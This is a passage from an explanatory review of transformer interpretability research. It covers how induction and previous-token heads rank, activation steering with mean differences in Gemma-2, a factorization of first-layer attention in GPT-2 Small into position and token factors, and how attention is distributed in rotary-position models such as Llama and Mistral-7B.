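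Three induction heads rank in the top 20, but the previous-token heads that supply them in the induction circuit rank near the bottom. The researchers suggest that previous-token heads apply one rule at every position, which an average can capture, whereas induction heads retrieve something specific to the text. Four of the top five heads copy information about absolute position, so a high rank does not imply in-context learning.

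The map of a grid would have to lie entirely in this difference, because web text contains no information about a grid invented in a prompt, and the order-free version of the mean field uses only which words occurred and how often. The study did not test graph tracing, but its split suggests that high accuracy on ordinary centroids is no evidence for or against the explanations of the grid.

The difference can also carry information about a task, but its size doesn't reliably show which attention heads matter. The researchers averaged the difference over prompts with solved examples and added it to Gemma-2's activations for a new question without examples. When they chose the heads with the largest differences, the model gave correct antonyms 76% of the time but correct capital cities only 1% of the time. When they chose heads by their measured effect on answers, the figures were 82% and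 91%.

### First-layer heads in GPT-2 that summarize nearby words

Some heads come close to the running averages found in small transformers. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied the first layer of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and split each attention weight into two factors:

$$a_i \approx \frac{p_i\, f(x_i)}{\sum_j p_j\, f(x_j)}.$$

The factor $p_i$ is the weight that position i would get if all tokens were identical, and $f(x_i)$ depends on the token there. If two positions have p = 0.6 and 0.4, and their tokens have f = 1 and 3, the products are 0.6 and 1.2. Dividing by their sum gives weights of one third and two thirds. For the heads that Gibson examined, this approximation typically puts only about 5% of the attention on the wrong positions.

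In six of the layer's 12 heads, p decays slowly with distance and f varies relatively little. The denominator averages over many tokens and stays fairly stable, so Gibson could replace it with a value measured on a single sample text. The six heads' combined output then becomes a weighted sum with one fixed contribution per token and is largely independent of word order.

Units in the feed-forward network can use this sum to recognize the kind of text. One responds to British and other Commonwealth English because words such as "London" and "colour" raise its input, while "Texas" and "color" lower it. Across 1,000 web texts, the predicted and actual contributions to such units had a median correlation of 0.95. The approximation is worse for texts such as the Bible, which have an unusual share of common function words. Gibson placed "the" at the current position in every test, so the tests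 do not measure how well the method works for other words.

### Attention in newer models

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token, which makes the effects of token and position easy to separate. Most newer models instead rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Gibson notes that an attention head in these models could give more attention to one token than another at some positions and less at others.

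Repeating a single token throughout the text isolates the effect of position. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that on such text, the attention of Llama 2, which encodes position by rotation, becomes uniform apart from a gradual decay with distance. In GPT-2, the first token keeps its large share of the attention.

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) scores heads in the Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families on whether their attention stays with positions or follows particular words. Some heads score high on both, which is possible only if their attention weights are nearly equal. Otherwise, swapping two words would show whether the attention stayed with the position or followed the word. So nearly uniform averaging also occurs in models released several years after GPT-2.

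However, most heads in newer models do not have one clean pattern. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, on 2,048-token passages from novels. About 60% of the attention went to sinks. Of the rest, 8.1% went to the previous token, and about half went to the latest 64 tokens, including the current one. The median head gave only 23% of its non-sink attention to its most common kind of target.

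The previous token receives about 3% of all attention in Mistral-7B. A toy model with a single previous-token head may describe the most important step in a random walk, but it leaves out most of the mixing in ordinary text.
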